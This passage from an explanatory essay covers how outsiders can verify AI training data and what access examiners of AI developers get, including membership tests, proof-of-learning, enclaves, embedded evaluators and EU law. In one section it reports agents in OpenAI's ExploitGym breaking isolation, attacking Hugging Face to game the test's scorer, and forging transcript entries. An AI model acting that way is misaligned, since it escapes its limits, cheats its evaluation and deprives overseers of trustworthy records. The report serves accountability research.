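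The lack of memorised text is only weak evidence that a model did not train on a document. All three models in the table trained on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, but he would have found almost no memorised text from it in any of them. Kadrey was a plaintiff in a copyright case against Meta, which developed the Llama models. The documents that membership tests identify also differ from those that models memorise. Of the 713 training documents that Hayes and colleagues identified correctly, the easiest to reproduce would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

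### Working back from the weights

The tests so far require the examiner to have a particular text in mind. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead start from a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, θ₀ and θ₁, and search public text for examples that could explain the change.

One step of training on a text x moves the weights in the direction −∇L(x, θ₀). The method looks for texts that would move them towards the final model:

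score of x = −∇L(x, θ₀) · (θ₁ − θ₀)

Suppose a model has two weights, and fine-tuning changed them by 2 and 1. A text that would change them by 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.5, while one that would change them by −0.1 and 0.2 scores zero. The highest-scoring texts tend to be very similar, so the program adds texts one at a time and takes account of those it has already chosen.

In one experiment, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 355 million weights to sort news articles into four topics. Their program then selected 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, and the fine-tuned model labelled them. A new model trained on these passages sorted 80% of articles correctly, compared with 66% for a model trained on randomly chosen passages and 88% for one trained on the real training data.

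The method could not recover the real data because the collection it searched didn't contain it. With a Llama model of 3 billion weights, the largest tested, the selected texts were far better for training than random ones, but they were almost the same distance from the real data (1.329, compared with 1.331 for the random texts). The method can therefore indicate what kind of data would have had a similar effect, but not which documents the developer used. It also requires the weights from before fine-tuning, and the experiments cover only fine-tuning, not pretraining.

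### Training records from the developer

A developer can support its claims about its training data by handing over a record of the training run. In 2021 Jia and others proposed a way to do this called proof-of-learning. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests using it to check that a company trained only on data from a public trust. The company keeps the same kind of log that an auditor could use to check a deletion, but saves the model's weights only at regular intervals. The trust then repeats the training for some of these intervals and compares the results with the saved weights.

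Other researchers soon found ways to cheat. A company can claim that its "random" starting weights were very close to the final ones, so that it only has to invent a short training history. It can also add carefully chosen noise to harmless examples so that training on them moves the weights in whatever direction it wants. Proof-of-learning was meant to settle who owns a model, so it only had to stop people from faking a record with less computing than honest training takes. A company that wants to hide illegal data might be willing to use more computing than that.

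In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) try to close these gaps by having the developer commit to a random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer then can't choose convenient starting weights or look for substitute batches, as in the forging attacks on deletion records.

They also found a cheap way to check the saved weights. For a text d and a set of weights W, they calculate

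M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

A model fits a text unusually well just after training on it, and then gradually forgets it. Suppose the average held-out loss is 3.2, and the loss on a block of text falls from 3.2 to 3.0 during the interval when the developer claims to have used it. M, the difference between the held-out loss and the block's loss, then jumps from 0 to 0.2. If the developer actually trained on something else, there should be no such jump. The verifier can test a small sample from every interval this way and retrain only the suspicious intervals, since retraining takes much more computing. Choi and colleagues estimate that this adds as little as 1.3% to the computing used for the original run. They showed the effect on GPT-2 and on Pythia models, including one with 1 billion weights.

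The checks caught every practical attack that others had published on proof-of-learning, but Choi and colleagues say their methods are "not provably robust". They also expect a verifier to miss a false record that differs from the truth in only a few examples. If a run has 1,000 intervals, the developer has hidden something in ten of them, and the verifier retrains 20 at random, she has only about an 18% chance of picking at least one of the ten. Yet a single book is enough for a copyright claim, and the 250 documents that were enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments could fit into very few intervals.

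### Proofs that keep the data secret

The verifier in this scheme sees the data, the code and the weights, and *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* notes that companies may be reluctant to reveal so much. A company could avoid revealing them by using a zero-knowledge proof, like those researchers have proposed for deletions. Before training, the company would publish a short cryptographic fingerprint of its dataset. Afterwards, it would prove that running a stated training procedure on data with this fingerprint produces the weights of the released model. Because the proof covers every step, substituting even one document would make it fail, unless the company could break the cryptography.

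Cryptographic proofs of training are difficult because they need so much computing. The company has to turn each calculation in training into a statement that it can prove, which takes much more work than the calculation itself. If it took 1,000 times as much, proving a one-month training run would take 83 years on the same machines. In 2023 Choi and colleagues called cryptographic verification of training impractically slow and chose their less certain checks for that reason. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) described research on such proofs as "nascent" and said that developers usually made general claims about their data that nobody could verify. Work has continued since then, including on the proofs of deletion in *zkUnlearner*.

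Even a perfect proof would show only that the company used data with a certain fingerprint. To find out whether the data includes a particular novel, someone would have to ask, and the company would have to prove its answer separately. The fingerprint proof also can't show whether the company had permission to use the data.

### Audits inside secure hardware

A cheaper way to keep the data secret is to let an auditor run programs on it without seeing it. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes such a system, built on the organisation's PySyft software. The company puts its real data on a server and gives the auditor a fake version with the same structure. She uses the fake data to write her program, then submits it. If the company approves the program, the server runs it on the real data and sends her only the result, such as the number of documents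 that contain a passage from the novel.

The auditor still has to trust the company to run her program honestly. A secure enclave, a special type of chip, can partly solve this problem. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, so others can send it data that only it can decrypt. The chip also produces a fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides can check this fingerprint before they send anything, so they know what will happen to their data. They have to trust the chip's design and its manufacturer, but they don't need the enormous computations of a zero-knowledge proof.

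OpenMined demonstrates the system on records of how people used a model and leaves training data for later articles. The AI company can also refuse to run any program, so an auditor would need a contract or a law to get answers to unwelcome questions.

An enclave can show that a certain program ran on the data inside it, but not that the company used this data for training. A company could remove the novel from its files before loading them, and even a thorough search by the auditor would miss it. To rule this out, she would need a link between the files and the weights, such as a training record that lets her repeat part of the training inside the enclave, or a data fingerprint that the company published before training began.

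## What examiners of deployed systems are allowed to see

Outsiders usually examine a commercial AI system under an agreement with its developer. The agreement determines what they can look at and for how long, which questions they may investigate, and what they may publish. In 2026 a few outsiders were able to do far more than send queries, and their reports describe both what they found and what they couldn't check.

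### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks on their own) try to exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from OpenAI's records. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI first agreed to let the three spend two days at its offices, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of one of its models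 for the analysis.

| Material | What the investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board | Some messages that agents exchanged elsewhere |
| Transcripts | About 1,300 records of what agents did, with their written reasoning | Small parts of most transcripts, and exact times for each action |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents | The unreleased research model that accounted for the other 95% |
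| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers | Answers to questions outside the agreed scope |
| OpenAI's computer systems | Extra datasets on request | The ability to search the systems themselves |

OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use the unreleased model either. The investigators could therefore read what the model had done, but couldn't change a prompt and see whether it would behave differently.

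The investigators also had to check whether OpenAI had given them the right transcripts. OpenAI had chosen the first set of about 285 by searching for signs of a break-in, which could easily have missed agents that helped in less obvious ways. It later searched for every agent that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They would have noticed a large gap in the transcripts, but they couldn't have detected anything missing from both the transcripts and the board messages, because OpenAI supplied both.

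The agents had also tampered with the records. Some had found a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries of this kind. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". All the false entries Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot, but the researchers couldn't rule out that agents had hidden others more carefully.

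Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators therefore had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, including mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. Wijk and colleagues thought the agents were often too ready to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and couldn't rule out that the agents had lied.

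The investigation still produced an explanation that nobody could have got by querying a released model. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit as instructed, and agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. So a known feature of the test contributed to the attack. Written reasoning can leave out real causes, but here it agrees with what hundreds of agents did over several days.

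The investigators couldn't examine how training had produced this behaviour. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including one about ExploitGym's role that OpenAI had asked them to add. The agreement excluded the origin of the behaviour in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and whether similar incidents had happened before. One researcher noted that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents, which could explain why they followed requests from the message board. Someone with the training data and saved checkpoints could have tested this, for example by checking whether the habit first appeared after that part of training. OpenAI also removed some details from the published report about how it had trained and used the research model.

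A month earlier, METR had described what a full investigation of such an incident should cover, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would work. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

### Evidence that only the examiners saw

METR had more time at Anthropic, where a small team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, employee surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models.

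METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Readers would need the underlying evidence to narrow this range, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

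Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He also accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work.

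METR kept the right to state when Anthropic had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see which conclusions they have to take on trust, but they can't check whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly. METR says much of that evidence can be interpreted in several ways.

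Access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what the company knew. Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models in August 2026, and METR also read a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set. METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

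A review can be useful even when the examiner mainly criticises the reasoning. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

### Evaluators inside the company

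Each of these examinations was a separate project with an end date. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that all leading AI companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day that his company would do so.

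Outside evaluators had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for signs that they covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model can do harm while its developer is still using it internally. The Hugging Face attack supports this argument, since the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI said it had never intended to release. Apollo also notes that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, and that an evaluator can't test those procedures by querying the model.

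Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They will be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about how Anthropic builds and releases them, and speak directly to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

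On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers published an open letter asking for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The letter's minimum conditions, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, are that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, that the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on what it finds.

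Accenture appears to fail the second condition. In December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in the reputation of the product it evaluates. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for its evaluations, although it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a common fund.

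METR avoids this conflict by refusing payment from AI companies, but it accepts free access to their models. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have also questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has far less money than Accenture and Anthropic plan to spend. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic has since announced that it is giving a METR team employee-like access too. Two evaluators with different sponsors could at least check each other's findings, if Anthropic shows both the same evidence.

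### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company depend on its staff to explain the records and point out what is missing. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR had been his job. He believed he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking company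 secrets. He denied leaking any, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI says the three researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to the company's statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its investigation found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. OpenAI denies firing them for raising safety concerns and says it remains committed to bringing in outside assessors.

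OpenAI also said it didn't think a public exchange about the dismissals would be productive, and the evidence that could settle the dispute is private. But the dismissals could affect evaluations whichever account is right. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong may decide it is safer to tell an evaluator very little.

### OpenAI's first embedded assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table combines the terms given by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The publisher of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses.)

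| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to and can withhold material for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons |
| METR | Models' behaviour and OpenAI's monitoring, in its largest run of training by trial and reward | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
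| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own safety tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | Models' internal computation during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI doesn't define; the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will publish some |

OpenAI says assessors can receive saved versions of models, source code, training data and test data, depending on what each evaluation needs, though OpenAI decides what that is. In principle, this covers both readings of the 2019 question about a model's "internal workflow". Goodfire could study the internal computation, and Apollo's access includes training data. This is a considerable change, because external evaluators had rarely if ever received either kind of access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

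Several researchers thought the terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval approaches Apollo's team, the team has to inform OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, which would probably deter employees who wanted to report a problem quietly.

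OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme because OpenAI set it up voluntarily and the assessors are credible, but agrees that it doesn't meet the pledge.

Apollo did obtain the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Unless assessors can describe what they didn't see, readers of a short report that finds no problem can't tell whether the assessors looked everywhere or OpenAI kept them away from the relevant records.

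### What developers disclose themselves

People without such an agreement have to rely on what developers publish. Companies usually release a new model with a system card, which describes the tests they ran and sometimes includes white-box results. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, Anthropic reports that harmful behaviour became more common in some tests when it suppressed activation patterns representing the idea that a situation was a test. This result is more credible because it counts against the developer's own product, but nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment or find out what other patterns Anthropic tried.

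The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives companies up to 100 points for disclosing particular facts, such as where their training data came from. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may reflect changes in the questions and the list of companies. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The index measures how much a company discloses, so a high score doesn't establish that the disclosures are accurate.

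### Inspection through the courts

A lawsuit can give outsiders access to records that a company wouldn't show voluntarily. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI over copyright agreed with the company on rules for inspecting its training data. Their representatives had to work at OpenAI's office in San Francisco, on a secure computer without internet access. They could take notes, but not bring recording devices or copy the data.

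In a separate case brought by *The New York Times*, OpenAI set up two virtual machines on which the newspaper's experts could search the data. The newspaper's lawyers told the court that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching before OpenAI engineers erased the results stored on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the original folder structure, so the lawyers couldn't use it to show where the articles had been in the data. They said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional, and OpenAI blamed a settings change the plaintiffs had requested.

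An inspection like this gives the novelist who suspects that a company used her book far better evidence than a membership test does. If the book is in the company's training files, she doesn't need to estimate a false-positive rate. But she has to sue and get past the early attempts to dismiss the case, and her experts have to trust that the company has supplied the right files.

### Access by law

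The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives regulators access without a lawsuit. Under Article 74, the authorities that supervise high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, are entitled to full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as they need it for their work. Validation data are examples that developers use to adjust a model before the final test. A provider can grant this access remotely, with security precautions.

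The rules for source code are stricter. An authority can demand the code only if it is needed to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests based on the data and documents have proved insufficient. For a learned model, an examiner may learn little from the code without the model's parameters. For some high-risk systems that need an independent body's approval before sale, an annex to the Act lets that body examine the trained model and its parameters if every other reasonable way of checking has failed.

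This order of access resembles Cen and Alur's proposal to start with less access and add more as the question requires. It may work badly for faults that an authority has no reason to suspect, because the authority must explain why it needs more access before it can look. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems also don't apply yet. In 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

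General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under different articles. Article 92 allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model if the provider's documents don't show whether it complies, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or other technical means, including the source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers that refuse. The article doesn't specify whether the experts would get activations or permission to fine-tune a copy, which determined the outcome of the sandbagging experiment.

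Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The Commission's template asks them to name large datasets and the websites from which they collected the most text. A newspaper could learn from this summary that a developer had collected text from its website. A novelist would learn much less, because providers don't have to list individual works, and a copy of her book could have come from any of thousands of sites. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish their summaries.

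### What a refused applicant can demand

The AI Act gives inspection rights to regulators, but EU data protection law also gives rights to the person a system has assessed. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice clarified these rights in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. She asked Dun & Bradstreet Austria how it had reached this result, and it argued that its method was a trade secret.

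The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

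For the loan applicant, this could be the counterfactual about her missed payments, which the lender can give without revealing its formula. But the court also required the explanation to reflect the procedure the company actually used. As with Le Merrer and Trédan's bouncer, an applicant can't check whether it does from a single explanation.

The judgment partly addresses this problem. If a company claims the information includes a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. A national law can't impose a blanket exclusion for trade secrets. The regulator could compare the explanation with the model itself, although with a large neural network it would face the same difficulties as any other examiner.

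### Reasons for limiting access

Developers' security concerns are reasonable. An evaluator with a copy of a company's weights gives thieves another place to attack, and evaluators are usually much smaller than developers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the second, attackers searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

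The usual way to limit the risk of theft is to have evaluators work on the developer's premises, as OpenAI did in August and plans to do with its new assessors. If nothing leaves the building, the risk hardly rises, so security is a weaker reason to restrict which questions evaluators may ask or which employees they may meet. Those restrictions may protect trade secrets, but they also protect the company from embarrassment, and an outsider often can't tell which purpose they serve.

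Trade secrets are a better reason for limiting what evaluators publish than for limiting what they see. METR's researchers saw the evidence that Anthropic later removed from their report, so they could still use it to reach a conclusion. Readers of the report can't check that reasoning. Anthropic could reduce this problem by showing the same material to a second evaluator or a regulator, neither of which would have to publish it. A developer might object that each additional reader could leak the secret, or later work for a competitor. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include a section on conflicts of interest and "cool off periods".

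Privacy matters most for records of what users typed. In the *New York Times* case, OpenAI objected on privacy grounds to handing over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. The court ordered OpenAI to hand them over with identifying details removed, and restricted who could read them. Removing names doesn't always hide who wrote a conversation, so secure hardware that returns only the result of an approved search would protect users better. An examiner could use it to count how often a passage occurs, but not to find out what happened when that requires reading the conversations.

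Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific claims about safety and that evaluators try to confirm or refute them. OpenAI might claim, for example, that its monitoring covers every agent it runs. The claim would determine which records and staff the evaluator needs, making it harder for the developer to grant access that looks impressive but leaves out something essential. However, a developer could avoid claims on subjects where it expects to do badly, so evaluators would also need time and permission to follow up what they come across, such as the remark that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate.
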